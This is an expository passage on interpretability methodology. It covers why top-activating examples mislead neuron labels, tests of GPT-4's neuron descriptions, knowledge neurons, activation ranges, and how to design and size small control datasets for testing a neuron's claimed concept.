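Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by distinguishing three ways a model can represent a concept. A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common in any kind of text. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only among sentences like those in one dataset. Sentences about a local concept have similar activations and so lie close together, but no direction, and therefore no neuron, measures how much of the concept a sentence contains.

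Local concepts are enough to make a neuron's top-activating sentences look like convincing evidence of its meaning. If song questions have activations near 3 on some neuron, mathematics questions near 2.8, and all other Quora questions lower values, the top ten will all be about songs, although the neuron hardly distinguishes songs from mathematics. Another dataset has different clusters, so its top ten will be about something else. In the study, a linear classifier could tell from the activations which of the four datasets most sentences came from, which shows that the datasets occupied different regions of activation space.

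To test this explanation, the researchers checked whether a neuron's top sentences were as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours in the full set of activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 for sentence lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one (p = 0.0004). The difference supports a role for local clusters, but both values are so low that it is unclear how much of the illusion the clusters explain.

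The top sentences are also unusual. The 1% of Quora questions most distant from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and a single question about a rap lyric filled 56 places. Leaving out the most distant 1%, or even 10%, didn't remove the illusion, so outliers don't fully explain it.

A more informative test uses the whole range of activations. For each neuron, the researchers divided a dataset's sentences into five equal groups, from lowest to highest activation, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. If a token becomes steadily more common or steadily rarer across the five groups, the neuron may track something related to it. The five counts can fall in 5! = 120 orders, and two of these are steady, so chance would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of cases. The actual share was between 23% and 30% in each dataset.

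In all four datasets, 1.6% of the pairs of neuron and token had a steady trend in the same direction. That is well above the roughly 0.06% expected if the trends in the four datasets were unrelated, which comes from multiplying their rates. (The 1.7% chance rate is for a single dataset.) BERT therefore has some global directions, but only about one in seventeen of the trends found in a typical dataset held in all four. Many of the trends that held involved very common words such as "can" and "is", which an annotator reading ten sentences would be unlikely to notice.

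### Testing written descriptions

A list of top examples also leaves out cases that could contradict a description, such as sentences that contain the concept but don't activate the neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) looked for such cases in what was then the largest collection of neuron descriptions. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activations from its description, and scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

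Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Let C be the test strings that a description covers, and A the strings on which the neuron's activation is above zero. They measured

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|C\cap A|}{|C|}\qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|C\cap A|}{|A|}$$

Low precision means the description often predicts activity when the neuron is inactive (false positives). Low recall means the neuron is often active on strings the description doesn't cover (misses). To look for false positives, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence using each one. To look for misses, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them. They also checked the test sentences by hand.

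Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so half of the strings that activated a neuron didn't fit its description. The harmonic mean of the two, F1, was 0.56, far better than the zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. Precision was 0.78 for descriptions of spelling and other aspects of form, and 0.62 for the rest.

When the researchers trained a linear probe on 16 neurons with similar descriptions, F1 rose to 0.73. They again used random neurons as a control, and a probe trained on 16 of them scored nearly as high, at 0.69.

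GPT-4's score could miss these errors because it was based on only ten passages per neuron, the five that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost never affect the score. Their own test would include "2001" in half of the sentences meant to fit the description.

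The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original descriptions. Bills and colleagues claimed only that a high-scoring description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations, but the new test counts any value above zero as active. Some of the misses may be weak responses that the descriptions were not meant to cover.

The second test measured whether the neurons carry the described concept into the model's answer. In the simplest version, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers replace one neuron's value with the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The researchers swapped values in larger and larger groups of neurons this way, in tasks about numbers, verb tenses, capital cities and other concepts. They ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept.

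On most tasks, neurons chosen in this way changed the answer about as often as random ones, though those for numbers did better. Neurons whose activations correlated with the concept did much better still, and in the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. So the tasks could detect neurons with a causal role, although the correlated neurons had an advantage because the researchers used the test inputs to find them. Changing a single neuron did not have the predicted effect in any task. A description can therefore be partly right about what activates a neuron and still be useless for choosing which neurons to edit.

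### Do some neurons store facts?

Claiming that single neurons hold particular facts goes further than describing what activates them. According to Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Dai and colleagues (2022) argued that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is stored in two to five MLP neurons. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero made the right answer less probable and left other answers largely unaffected.

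The search for these neurons uses integrated gradients to score neurons on many prompts about the same fact. It keeps those that reach at least 20% of the highest score on a large enough share of the prompts. In their version, Niu and colleagues started this share at 70% and raised or lowered it until two to five neurons remained. The small number of neurons therefore partly results from how the search was set up.

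Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar, where the expected change is easier to define. In "Carl cures those horses", BERT has to choose "those" over "that". They searched separately for each of 283 determiner-noun pairs, using 1,000 sentence contexts. One neuron appeared in the results for every pair with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". By the standards of the previous section, this result is extremely stable.

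When the researchers set this neuron to zero, plural words such as "these", "both" and "several" became less probable, as expected from the label "plural". But so did "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but can also go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The researchers conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

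The shifts in probability rarely changed BERT's choice. Across four sets of such sentences, editing the neurons lowered the share of correct choices by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. For facts, the paper cites an evaluation by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues (2023) in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 2% to 48% of cases, depending on the model and the questions.

A second method, ROME, from Meng and colleagues (2022), edits the weights of an MLP layer instead of the activations of single neurons. It produced the intended answer in at least 96% of cases, but often didn't change the answers to related prompts. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth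 pain". Niu and colleagues found the same weakness in larger sets of questions and in Llama 2, a newer model.

They argue that something that changes with the wording in this way isn't knowledge. Anyone who knows that the capital of Canada is Ottawa also knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, and believes the same things about toothache as about tooth pain. They think MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", meaning regularities about which words go with which, and that the final answer also depends on attention and the rest of the network.

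This argument is stronger against the idea that each fact is stored in a single place than against the idea that neurons store facts at all. The tests with reversed and reworded questions used ROME, so they don't directly test the neurons that Dai and colleagues identified. We would also expect edits to fail to transfer if the model stored "Canada → Ottawa" and "Ottawa → Canada" in separate places, or kept several copies of each. The edited weights would then hold one part of the fact, and whether that part counts as "knowledge" is partly a matter of definition. But changing what a model says about Canada's capital in one wording clearly doesn't show that the edited weights are its only record of the fact.

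### Activation ranges

Some neurons may have several meanings at once, which researchers call polysemanticity. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, a paper that a journal published in 2026, propose to assign a concept to a range of a neuron's activations instead of to the whole neuron. If μ is the neuron's average on texts with the concept and σ is the standard deviation, the range is

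$$[\mu-2.5\,\sigma,\ \mu+2.5\,\sigma]$$

They found that the activations for one concept roughly follow a bell curve, so this range contains nearly all of them. They also read news items from different points in the distributions. For a neuron in Llama 3.2 3B that they associate with science and technology, items with activations near the average were about subjects such as microprocessors, while those at the upper end mixed technology with business. Someone who read only the upper-end items could easily have chosen a different label.

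To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to make a model fail to recognise one category of text without affecting the others. They selected 50% of the neurons in GPT-2's second-to-last layer, or 30% in Llama's, and set them to zero either always or only when the activation fell within the range for that category. The table gives the loss of accuracy, where 1 would be a fall from 100% to zero:

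| Model and task | Target category, whole neurons | Target category, ranges | Other categories, whole neurons | Other categories, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Llama, news topics | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Llama, emotions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
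| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.66 |

Ranges did less damage to the other categories in every row and had almost the same effect on the target. The ranges worked well in GPT-2, which the researchers had fine-tuned for each task. In Llama, which was given only a few examples in the prompt, the other categories still lost between 0.48 and 0.66, so the ranges were far from specific to one concept.

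The width of the ranges helps explain this. If the activations for two concepts have the same standard deviation, their ranges are separate only when the averages are at least five standard deviations apart. With averages two standard deviations apart, the distributions can look distinct on a graph, but the range for one concept still contains about 69% of the activations for the other.

The main experiments also calculate and test the ranges on the same dataset. They show that a neuron can separate the categories in one news collection better than a single label suggests, but they don't address the problem with neuron 221. The range for "business" might be different in another collection.

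### Altered prompts and neutral additions

Smaller changes to the input test whether which neurons are selected depends on details of the wording. In the preprint *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) look for neurons that affect whether a language model refuses a harmful request. They rank each neuron by the product of two numbers: how much its activation changes when they alter the prompt, and how strongly its output pushes the model towards or away from refusal. They alter prompts by swapping neighbouring letters in the words that signal danger, by replacing those words with a blank, and by using a topic-matched prompt for comparison.

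Each alteration produced its own list of 50 neurons:

| Alterations compared | Shared neurons | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters and topic-matched prompt | 36 | 0.56 |
| Swapped letters and removed words | 32 | 0.47 |
| Topic-matched prompt and removed words | 31 | 0.45 |

These are overlaps between pairs of lists, so the number of neurons in all three lists can't exceed the smallest overlap, 31. Of the 50 neurons in the list for swapped letters, 36 are also in one of the other two lists and 32 are in the other, so at least 36 + 32 − 50 = 18 are in all three.

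The method itself produces some of this agreement, because the second number in the product depends only on the model's weights and so is the same for all three alterations. A neuron with a strong effect on refusal is more likely to rank high in every list, even if its activation responds differently to swapped letters and missing words.

*WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, makes an even milder change by adding neutral words before the prompt. Its method looks for the smallest set of units whose activations, when held fixed, keep the model's next word the same as the prompt changes. The units belong to a replacement model trained to imitate the original, Gemma 2 2B, with parts that are easier to interpret, so they are not Gemma's own neurons.

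Adding a neutral prefix to sentences from film reviews changed the new method's set of selected units by an average Jaccard distance (one minus the overlap) of 0.048. For the units ranked highest by Circuit Tracer, an existing tool, the distance was 0.166 for the top three, 0.190 for the top five and 0.052 for the top ten. The new method was clearly more stable than the top-three and top-five lists, but its lead over the top ten is negligible given the variation in both results. Circuit Tracer's lists were less stable on statements of fact, with distances between 0.212 and 0.260.

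The new method's sets contained only 1.5 units on average, so a distance of 0.048 means that most sets didn't change. This may be because classifying reviews requires very few different answers, and a unit that promotes the word "positive" could be enough to preserve that answer after any favourable review. The selection would then be stable without showing how the model recognised the review as favourable.

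### Three reasons why a label can fail

When a neuron's label fits one set of texts but not another, the label may be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' study, one neuron had the description "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers replaced words such as "minor" and "negligible" with opposites such as "major" and "drastic", and the neuron responded about as strongly. A label about the size of a change would fit both groups of words. The researchers inspected 100 descriptions with misses and found errors involving opposites in at least six. A replacement label should predict the neuron's activations in both the old and new texts, though there may be no such label for the local clusters in BERT.

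In other cases, the label is correct but incomplete because the neuron has several functions. In most of the misses that Huang and colleagues inspected, the neurons responded to inputs that were unrelated to their descriptions but formed coherent concepts of their own. Such a neuron needs a new label in addition to the old one, perhaps with a separate activation range for each, because either label alone would be incomplete.

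A function can also be real but appear only in some contexts. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to weekdays after the word "on" but missed many without it. BERT's dataset-level directions are similar, as are the circuits that, according to Wu and colleagues, change with the prompt template. Such labels need a stated condition, because discarding them when they fail on other texts would lose a true finding. The same applies to lists of neurons, such as the hallucination neurons that differed between sets of questions.

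These cases can be hard to tell apart. The weekday neuron also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after "on", so it could have two functions that both depend on the preposition, or a single function that covers many kinds of noun after "on". If it has a single function, "days of the week" was the wrong label from the start. Deciding between these possibilities requires sentences that vary the noun and the preposition separately.

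## How is a small control dataset built?

Researchers could find out what the weekday neuron responds to by building a small control dataset from four kinds of phrases: weekdays after "on", weekdays after other words, company names after "on", and company names after other words. These phrases vary the claimed concept (weekdays) and the rival cue (the word "on") separately, which ordinary text rarely does. They test the neuron itself, whereas a control task with random labels tests a probe.

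### From a claim to a set of examples

A label such as "country names" is too vague to fail a test, so the first step is to turn it into a prediction. For example, the neuron should be much more active on country names, in whatever form they appear, than on other words. This prediction could fail because the neuron responds to things that aren't countries or misses some countries. If the claim is about the model's behaviour, the prediction is that switching the neuron off should make answers about countries worse and leave other answers unchanged.

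The next step is to list rival cues that could also explain the neuron's activity. A supposed country neuron might instead respond to capital letters, long words, a few very common words such as "America", a position in the sentence, or any word after "the government of". In multiple-choice questions, the rivals include the letter of the correct answer, its place in the list and the format of the prompt. The selection set is a good place to look for these cues, because any feature that separated countries from other words there could have produced the neuron's high score.

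Simple rules can then produce examples for which the claim and the cue lead to different predictions. A word list supplies countries and personal names, a template such as "We talked about ___ yesterday" keeps the context the same, and one line of code changes capitals to lower case. Pattern matching can instead find natural sentences, such as those that mention a country without "in" before it. Anyone can read these rules to see what varies between examples.

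It helps to change as little as possible between two prompts, as Huang and colleagues did when they replaced "minor" with "major". Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the effect of whatever the prompts share. But even a one-word change can alter several things. "France" and "Maria" differ in meaning, in how common they are, and perhaps in number of tokens.

Someone then has to check the labels by hand, because rules mislabel some examples. Chad and Jordan are personal names as well as countries, and in lower case, "turkey" is a bird and "china" is porcelain. A small set is short enough for one person to read in full. That person should check the labels without seeing the neuron's activations, or they may find reasons to remove examples that don't fit the explanation.

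The model must also be able to do the task. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) wanted to find neurons involved in dividing sentences into phrases, but their three models scored below 20% on the standard dataset. They wrote an easier version, since a model that can't do a task may have no mechanism for it. For the country neuron, one could check whether the model completes "the capital of france is" correctly. If it does, it evidently recognises the country in lower case.

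Before measuring activations on the new examples, researchers should write down what result would count as a pass. They might require that the average activation be at least 1.0 higher for countries than for other words, and that this difference be larger than the one due to capitals. Without such a rule, they could easily call any small difference in the right direction a success.

The control dataset must not be used to choose the neuron, its label or the threshold for calling it active. If the neuron fails the test and the results suggest a better label, that label must be tested on new examples, because the old ones were used to choose it.

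### A supposed country neuron

The following averages are invented. They show how a neuron with the label "country" might respond to four groups of words:

| | Capitalised | Lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 2.1 ("France") | 0.4 ("france") |
| Other words | 1.9 (personal names, "Maria") | 0.2 (common nouns, "table") |

The effect of capitalisation is the average of the left column minus the average of the right column:

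$$\frac{2.1+1.9}{2}-\frac{0.4+0.2}{2}=1.7$$

The effect of being a country is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row:

$$\frac{2.1+0.4}{2}-\frac{1.9+0.2}{2}=0.2$$

The country effect is far below the required 1.0, so the label is wrong. The neuron responds to "Maria" almost as strongly as to "France", and it hardly responds to "france".

A typical selection set could easily hide this. If it contained only capitalised country names and lower-case common nouns, the difference of 2.1 − 0.2 = 1.9 would seem to come entirely from the words being countries, although 1.7 of it comes from capitalisation and 0.2 from being a country.

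These numbers don't establish that "capitalised word" is the right label, though. The other words in the left column are personal names, while those in the right column are common nouns, so they differ in more than capitalisation. The neuron might respond to names of any kind in their usual spelling, but not to "Table" at the start of a sentence. Testing this would require adding capitalised common nouns and lower-case personal names.

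The two effects can also mislead without the four averages behind them. Suppose capitalised personal names averaged 0.5 instead of 1.9. The capitalisation effect would be 1.0 and the country effect 0.9, which sounds like a neuron that responds about equally to both properties. But only one of the four groups would activate it strongly, countries in their usual spelling. To detect such cases, one can compare the effect of capitals on countries with their effect on other words:

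$$(2.1-0.4)-(0.5-0.2)=1.4$$

In the original example, this difference (the interaction) is 1.7 − 1.7 = 0, so capitals matter equally for both kinds of words. When the interaction is large, the label needs a condition, such as "countries with a capital letter".

### Shuffling the answer options

Li and colleagues looked for neurons that help or hinder language models on four tasks, such as identifying the type of a name or answering commonsense questions. They used two sizes of Llama 2 and a similar model, Baichuan 2. Every question had four options, so a model could be right by luck or because it favoured one letter. To reduce this problem, they made three versions of each question with the options in different orders, and counted a question as understood only if the model answered at least two versions correctly.

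A model that guesses at random gets a single question right 25% of the time. Its chance of getting at least two of three right is

$$3\left(\tfrac14\right)^2\tfrac34+\left(\tfrac14\right)^3=\tfrac{10}{64}\approx 0.16$$

The stricter rule makes lucky passes less likely but still possible. Requiring all three would cut the chance of a lucky pass to under 2%. A model that always answers "A" can't pass if the correct answer is in a different place each time, but it sometimes can if the order is randomized.

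The researchers also used the three versions to choose neurons, by adding up each neuron's integrated gradients scores across them. A neuron that merely favours the letter A helps when A is correct and hurts otherwise. For example, it might raise the probability of A by 0.3 and lower that of each other option by 0.1. If A is correct in one of the three versions, the neuron's total is 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. A neuron that adds 0.2 to the probability of the correct answer wherever it appears gets 0.6. With four versions, one for each position of the correct answer, the first neuron's total would be zero.

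When the researchers switched off 200 neurons selected by an earlier method called QRNCA, the smaller Llama model's accuracy on commonsense questions fell by 13%, from 56% to about 49%, but the number of questions it understood by the stricter count stayed the same. Accuracy alone would have suggested that those neurons matter for commonsense reasoning. However, the stricter count could also have stayed the same because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

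The wrong options served as another control. On 300 questions about types of names, strengthening the neurons chosen by QRNCA raised the probability of the correct option by 139% on average, but also raised that of the wrong options by 106%. Many of these neurons therefore seem to promote answer letters in general. With the neurons chosen by Li and colleagues, the probability of the correct option rose by 184% and that of the wrong ones fell by about 20%. This comparison favors their method because it scores neurons by the correct option's share of the four options' total probability.

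It isn't clear how much the shuffling improved the choice of neurons. Li and colleagues never repeated their search without it, and they added up QRNCA's scores the same way. They also don't seem to have kept selection fully separate from testing. They used five questions per task to find neurons and 100 others to test them, but then tried eleven mixtures of helpful and harmful neurons and reported the best result, apparently on those same 100 questions.

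Shuffling removes only cues that depend on the order of the options. In the sentiment task, the options were "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "not sure", and "not sure" was never correct. A model that had learned only this would guess among the other three and pass the two-out-of-three rule 26% of the time. The style of the wrong answers could also be a cue. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the wrong answers for the task of dividing sentences into phrases, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

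### Sorting sums by a rule

Arithmetic is convenient for control datasets because a program can label every example without error. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, studied how Llama 3 8B adds numbers. They sampled 10,000 sums with answers up to 999, which the model reads and writes as single tokens. The model got 92.0% right. They then replaced neurons' activations, one neuron at a time, with those from other calculations, and identified the 320 neurons with the largest effect. Switching off all 320 reduced accuracy to 0.3%, while switching off 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%.

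Earlier research had suggested that such neurons follow simple rules, for example by promoting answers that end in 6. Du and colleagues first tried to label the neurons the way that research had. For each neuron, they took the sums that activated it most and checked whether these followed a rule about one of the answer's digits. Only 66 of the 320 neurons matched any of the rules. Some of the others may follow rules about the numbers being added, which this test didn't check.

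They then sorted the sums by the digits of their answers and trained a linear classifier on 8,000 of them to predict each digit from the 320 activations. They used the classifier's weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To test the ranking for 6, they switched off its top neurons and compared accuracy on sums ending in 6 with accuracy on other sums. With up to 50 neurons switched off, accuracy fell much more on the sums ending in 6. If the neurons supported addition in general, accuracy would have fallen about equally on both groups.

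A comparison with all other sums together can still miss a rival cue. Suppose the neurons for 6 support all even answers, and switching them off ruins 90% of even answers and no odd ones. Four of the nine other final digits are even, so if all final digits are equally common, switching the neurons off ruins only 40% of the other sums. The gap between 90% and 40% would look like good evidence for a rule about 6. Showing the results for each final digit separately would reveal the mistake, because answers ending in 4 would be ruined as often as those ending in 6.

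Du and colleagues' other main experiment makes this explanation unlikely. They switched off 50 neurons for the correct final digit and set 50 neurons for a different digit to their typical values for that digit. On average, this changed the answer to one ending in the chosen digit in 81% of cases. Neurons that only distinguished odd from even could not have produced a specific digit.

The choice of digit also determines which cues the sums can rule out. The last digit of a random sum is almost independent of the last digit of the first number, so a neuron that responds to "first number ends in 6" won't be mistaken for one that responds to "answer ends in 6". But large answers usually come from large numbers, so a neuron that responds to large inputs could look like a neuron for answers in the 900s. Pairs such as 449 + 449 = 898 and 451 + 451 = 902 would help tell them apart, because the inputs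 are almost the same size but the answers start with different digits.

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) used a program to search for the rules, with suggestions from a language model. Their preprint, *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, covers all four arithmetic operations on whole numbers below 300. A rule might be "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". They divided the calculations into those that match a rule and those that don't, and looked for neurons whose ablation changed whether the answer was right. Their neurons are coordinates of the MLP's output, not its hidden units. Each comparison used either only calculations that the model had originally answered correctly or only those it had got wrong, so that a change meant the same thing in the matching and non-matching groups.

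For each neuron they found, they learned a new rule to predict which answers would change when they ablated that neuron. They scored these predictions on held-out examples with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses. Across three models and two tasks (arithmetic and harmful requests), 399 neurons had a rule that scored at least 0.70.

To test whether the original rules mattered, the researchers also shuffled the labels for right and wrong answers before extracting rules. These deliberately false rules led to only 124 neurons with good rules of their own, compared with 399 for the original rules. That is still nearly a third as many, so finding some neurons with good rules doesn't show that the starting rule was true. Grouping examples by the similarity of the model's internal states, instead of using a starting rule, led to 342 such neurons,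 which suggests that true rules added fairly little to the search.

The false rules mainly reduced the number of neurons the search found. It produced 242 neurons with any rule, compared with 1,486 when it used the real rules. About half of the 242 had a good rule, but only 27% of the 1,486 did. A search that started from a false rule could still end with a good one because the researchers learned each neuron's final rule from the effects of ablating it.

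### Matching images with controls

Images are harder to vary by rule than words or sums. For his master's thesis, *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) collected images for ten neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. The concepts these neurons supposedly respond to include fire, sailboats, puppies and Donald Trump. Bocini gathered about 30 images per concept from the web, checked them by hand, and added control images of similar visual complexity that lacked the concept.

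The first score estimates how often a random image of the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. If d is the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation, the score is approximately

$$S=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. With no difference, S is 0.5, and when d is 2, it is 0.92. All ten neurons scored between 0.999 and 1.000.

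These scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Bocini had chosen the neurons partly by comparing their responses to concept and control images, so he had already screened out neurons that would score badly. The comparison was also easy because it included images of the other concepts. A neuron that responds to open sea would separate sailboats from mushrooms, puppies and flames without responding to boats at all. Testing for this would require adding pictures of empty sea to the controls and sailboats on land to the concept set.

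Bocini's other tests did distinguish the neurons. He added noise to the images, rearranged parts of them, or made small changes computed to disturb the network. He kept only altered images in which people still recognised the concept, and compared the average activations before and after. On a scale where 1 means no change, the puppy neuron scored 0.04 and the neuron for Arabic writing 0.48, the highest of the ten. A neuron that tracks puppies should respond to any recognisable puppy, so the low score counts against the label. But altered images may disturb the network as a whole, in which case the puppy neuron would score low even if its label were correct.

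He also used an optimisation method called DeepDream to generate images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible. The images for the Trump neuron activated it more than photographs of Trump did, but no participant recognised him in them. Photographs of Trump are therefore not the neuron's strongest stimulus, although the generated images are very unlike those in ordinary use.

Another score measured how often people named the concept in images that activated the neuron, including the generated ones. It ranged from 0.20 for puppies to 0.87 for fire. A low score can have causes other than a wrong label. Participants had to type two nouns for what they saw, so "kangaroo" for a picture with the label "Australia" may count as wrong even if the picture and the neuron are fine. The thesis therefore shows that near-perfect separation from control images can accompany very different results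 on other tests, but not which of the ten labels are wrong.

### Planting the right answer

In all these studies, the true function of the neurons is unknown. To test an explanation method, researchers can build a network whose workings they know. In the 2010s and early 2020s, a common approach was to create data with a known pattern and train a network on it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *AttributionLab* that a network trained this way may not use the whole pattern. They trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both indicated the right answer. It reached 100% accuracy, but used only the objects at the edge. An explanation that correctly pointed only to the edge would have received a lower score for ignoring the centre.

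So they set the weights of a network by hand. Its task was to find the most common foreground colour in an image. One type of neuron detects a particular colour, such as orange with the red, green and blue values 255, 127 and 0:

$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{255}(r)+I_{127}(g)+I_0(b)-2\big)$$

Each I is 1 if the value matches exactly and 0 otherwise, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. C is therefore 3 − 2 = 1 if all three values match, and 0 if only two do. This makes the label "orange" certain, unlike any label for a trained neuron.

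Zhang and colleagues used their networks to test methods that identify important pixels rather than neurons, but one finding is also relevant to neuron scores. Integrated gradients failed their test when its baseline was black, a common default, and passed when the baseline matched the true background, a very dark grey. A small error in the baseline can therefore make the method identify the wrong pixels.

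The network with two identical neurons is the same idea applied to neuron rankings, since we know exactly what A and B do. A method that fails on such a network may also fail on a trained one. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, as Zhang and colleagues say of their own test, because a trained network may be very different from a designed one.

### When the control dataset is at fault

A neuron can fail a control test because the examples are bad. The simplest problem is wrong labels. Suppose a share e₁ of the supposed countries aren't countries, and a share e₂ of the other words are. If the mislabelled words activate the neuron as much as correctly labelled words of their true kind, the measured difference is

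$$(1-e_1-e_2)\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the true difference. With 10% errors in each group, a difference of 2.0 shrinks to 1.6. Errors that affect only one version of the words are more dangerous. If "turkey", "china" and "chad" appear among the lower-case countries, a true country neuron will respond less to that group and seem to depend on capitals. Reading every example catches most such errors. It is best to remove an ambiguous word from both the capitalised and the lower-case group, so that the groups still contain the same countries.

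Templates also produce text that people rarely write. A neuron may respond to "We talked about France yesterday" but not to natural sentences, or the other way round. Using several templates and reporting the results for each shows whether one of them is responsible for the overall result. Researchers can also test natural sentences with the same contrast, such as informal messages with uncapitalized country names. These sentences will vary in other ways too, but if they give the same result as the templates, the templates' odd wording probably isn't the cause.

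A control dataset also tests only the cues that someone thought of. The four groups in the country example can't reveal that a neuron responds to words after "in", because every sentence uses the same template. To find other cues, researchers can read natural examples from the neuron's whole range of activations, especially strong responses that the label doesn't predict. They can also ask a colleague who doesn't know the proposed label to describe the examples. Sovrano and colleagues used a language model to compare a model's successes and failures and generate properties that might separate them, and researchers could use the same approach to find rival cues. Each new cue then needs its own control examples. Even if a neuron passes all these tests, researchers can't be certain they have tested every cue.

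Failures on unfamiliar input are the hardest to interpret. To study them, Zhang and colleagues added parts to their network that behaved unpredictably whenever an image contained a colour absent from the original images. They then used a common test of explanations, which inserts pixels in order of their supposed importance and tracks the output. The correlation between the test's ranking of explanation methods and the true ranking was 0.42 without the extra parts and 0.02 with them. The output changed because the images were unfamiliar, even when the inserted pixels were unimportant.

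The same could happen with "france" if the word was rare in the model's training data or is split into unusual tokens. It helps to check that the model still gives Paris as the capital of "france", and to test other neurons on the same words. If neurons for animals and professions also activate less in lower case, the unusual spelling is affecting the model in general. Bocini kept only altered images that people recognised, but CLIP may fail to recognise some of these. One could also leave out the altered images that CLIP no longer matches with the caption "a photo of a puppy".

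The supposed country neuron's low average on "france" might reflect the odd spelling. That wouldn't explain its high average on "Maria", because capitalised names are common in ordinary text. If a label says that a neuron responds only to countries, strong responses to other familiar words are therefore better evidence that the label is wrong than weak responses to countries written in unusual forms.

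## How many examples does a control dataset need?

A handful of words can test the supposed country neuron, provided the prediction is made before the neuron's activations are measured. Suppose we predict that the neuron will be more active on each of five countries than on any of five other words. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten words rank highest. If the neuron has nothing to do with countries, all 252 are equally likely, so the prediction would come true by luck only 0.4% of the time. Searching a whole network with the same ten words is far more likely to produce a false match, because any of hundreds of thousands of neurons could pass the test by luck.

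### Perfect separation by luck

If n examples have the concept and n don't, an unrelated neuron separates the two groups perfectly with probability

$$\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

The 2 is there because a search usually also accepts neurons that are less active on the concept. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives the expected number of lucky ones. Gemma 3 4B, in which Cavus and colleagues looked for hallucination neurons, has 34 layers of 10,240 MLP neurons, or 348,160 in total. If none of them were related to the concept, the results would be:

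| Examples with and without the concept | Chance for one neuron | Expected number of lucky neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 2 in 12,870 | 54 |
| 10 and 10 | 2 in 184,756 | 4 |
| 15 and 15 | 2 in 155,117,520 | 0.0045 |

With ten countries and ten other words, a search would find about four unrelated neurons that separate the two groups perfectly by chance. Most searches also accept imperfect neurons. An AUROC of 0.95 allows 5 of the 100 pairs of a country and another word to be in the wrong order, and about 72 unrelated neurons would reach that score.

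Matched pairs can make a neuron more likely to pass by luck. If it only has to respond more strongly to the same member of each pair, passing with ten pairs is like getting the same result on ten coin tosses. About 680 neurons would pass by luck, and it takes 24 pairs to bring the expected number below 0.05.

These counts assume that a neuron never has the same activation on two examples. Ties make strict separation harder, so they can only lower the counts. Correlation between neurons doesn't change the expected number that separate the examples by chance, but it makes those neurons occur in groups.

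The more important assumption is that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that for an unrelated neuron every assignment of the labels is equally likely. It fails if all the country names are capitalised and the other words aren't, because any neuron that responds to capital letters will separate the two groups, however many examples there are.

Reusing words also breaks the assumption of independence. Two countries and two other words, each in five templates, give ten sentences of each kind. But if a neuron responds to the word and hardly to the template, there are effectively only two examples of each kind, and a third of unrelated neurons will separate them perfectly. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes this error of treating related measurements as independent. He found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*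 and suspected it in another 36%. One remedy is to average each word's activations over the templates and count words instead of sentences.

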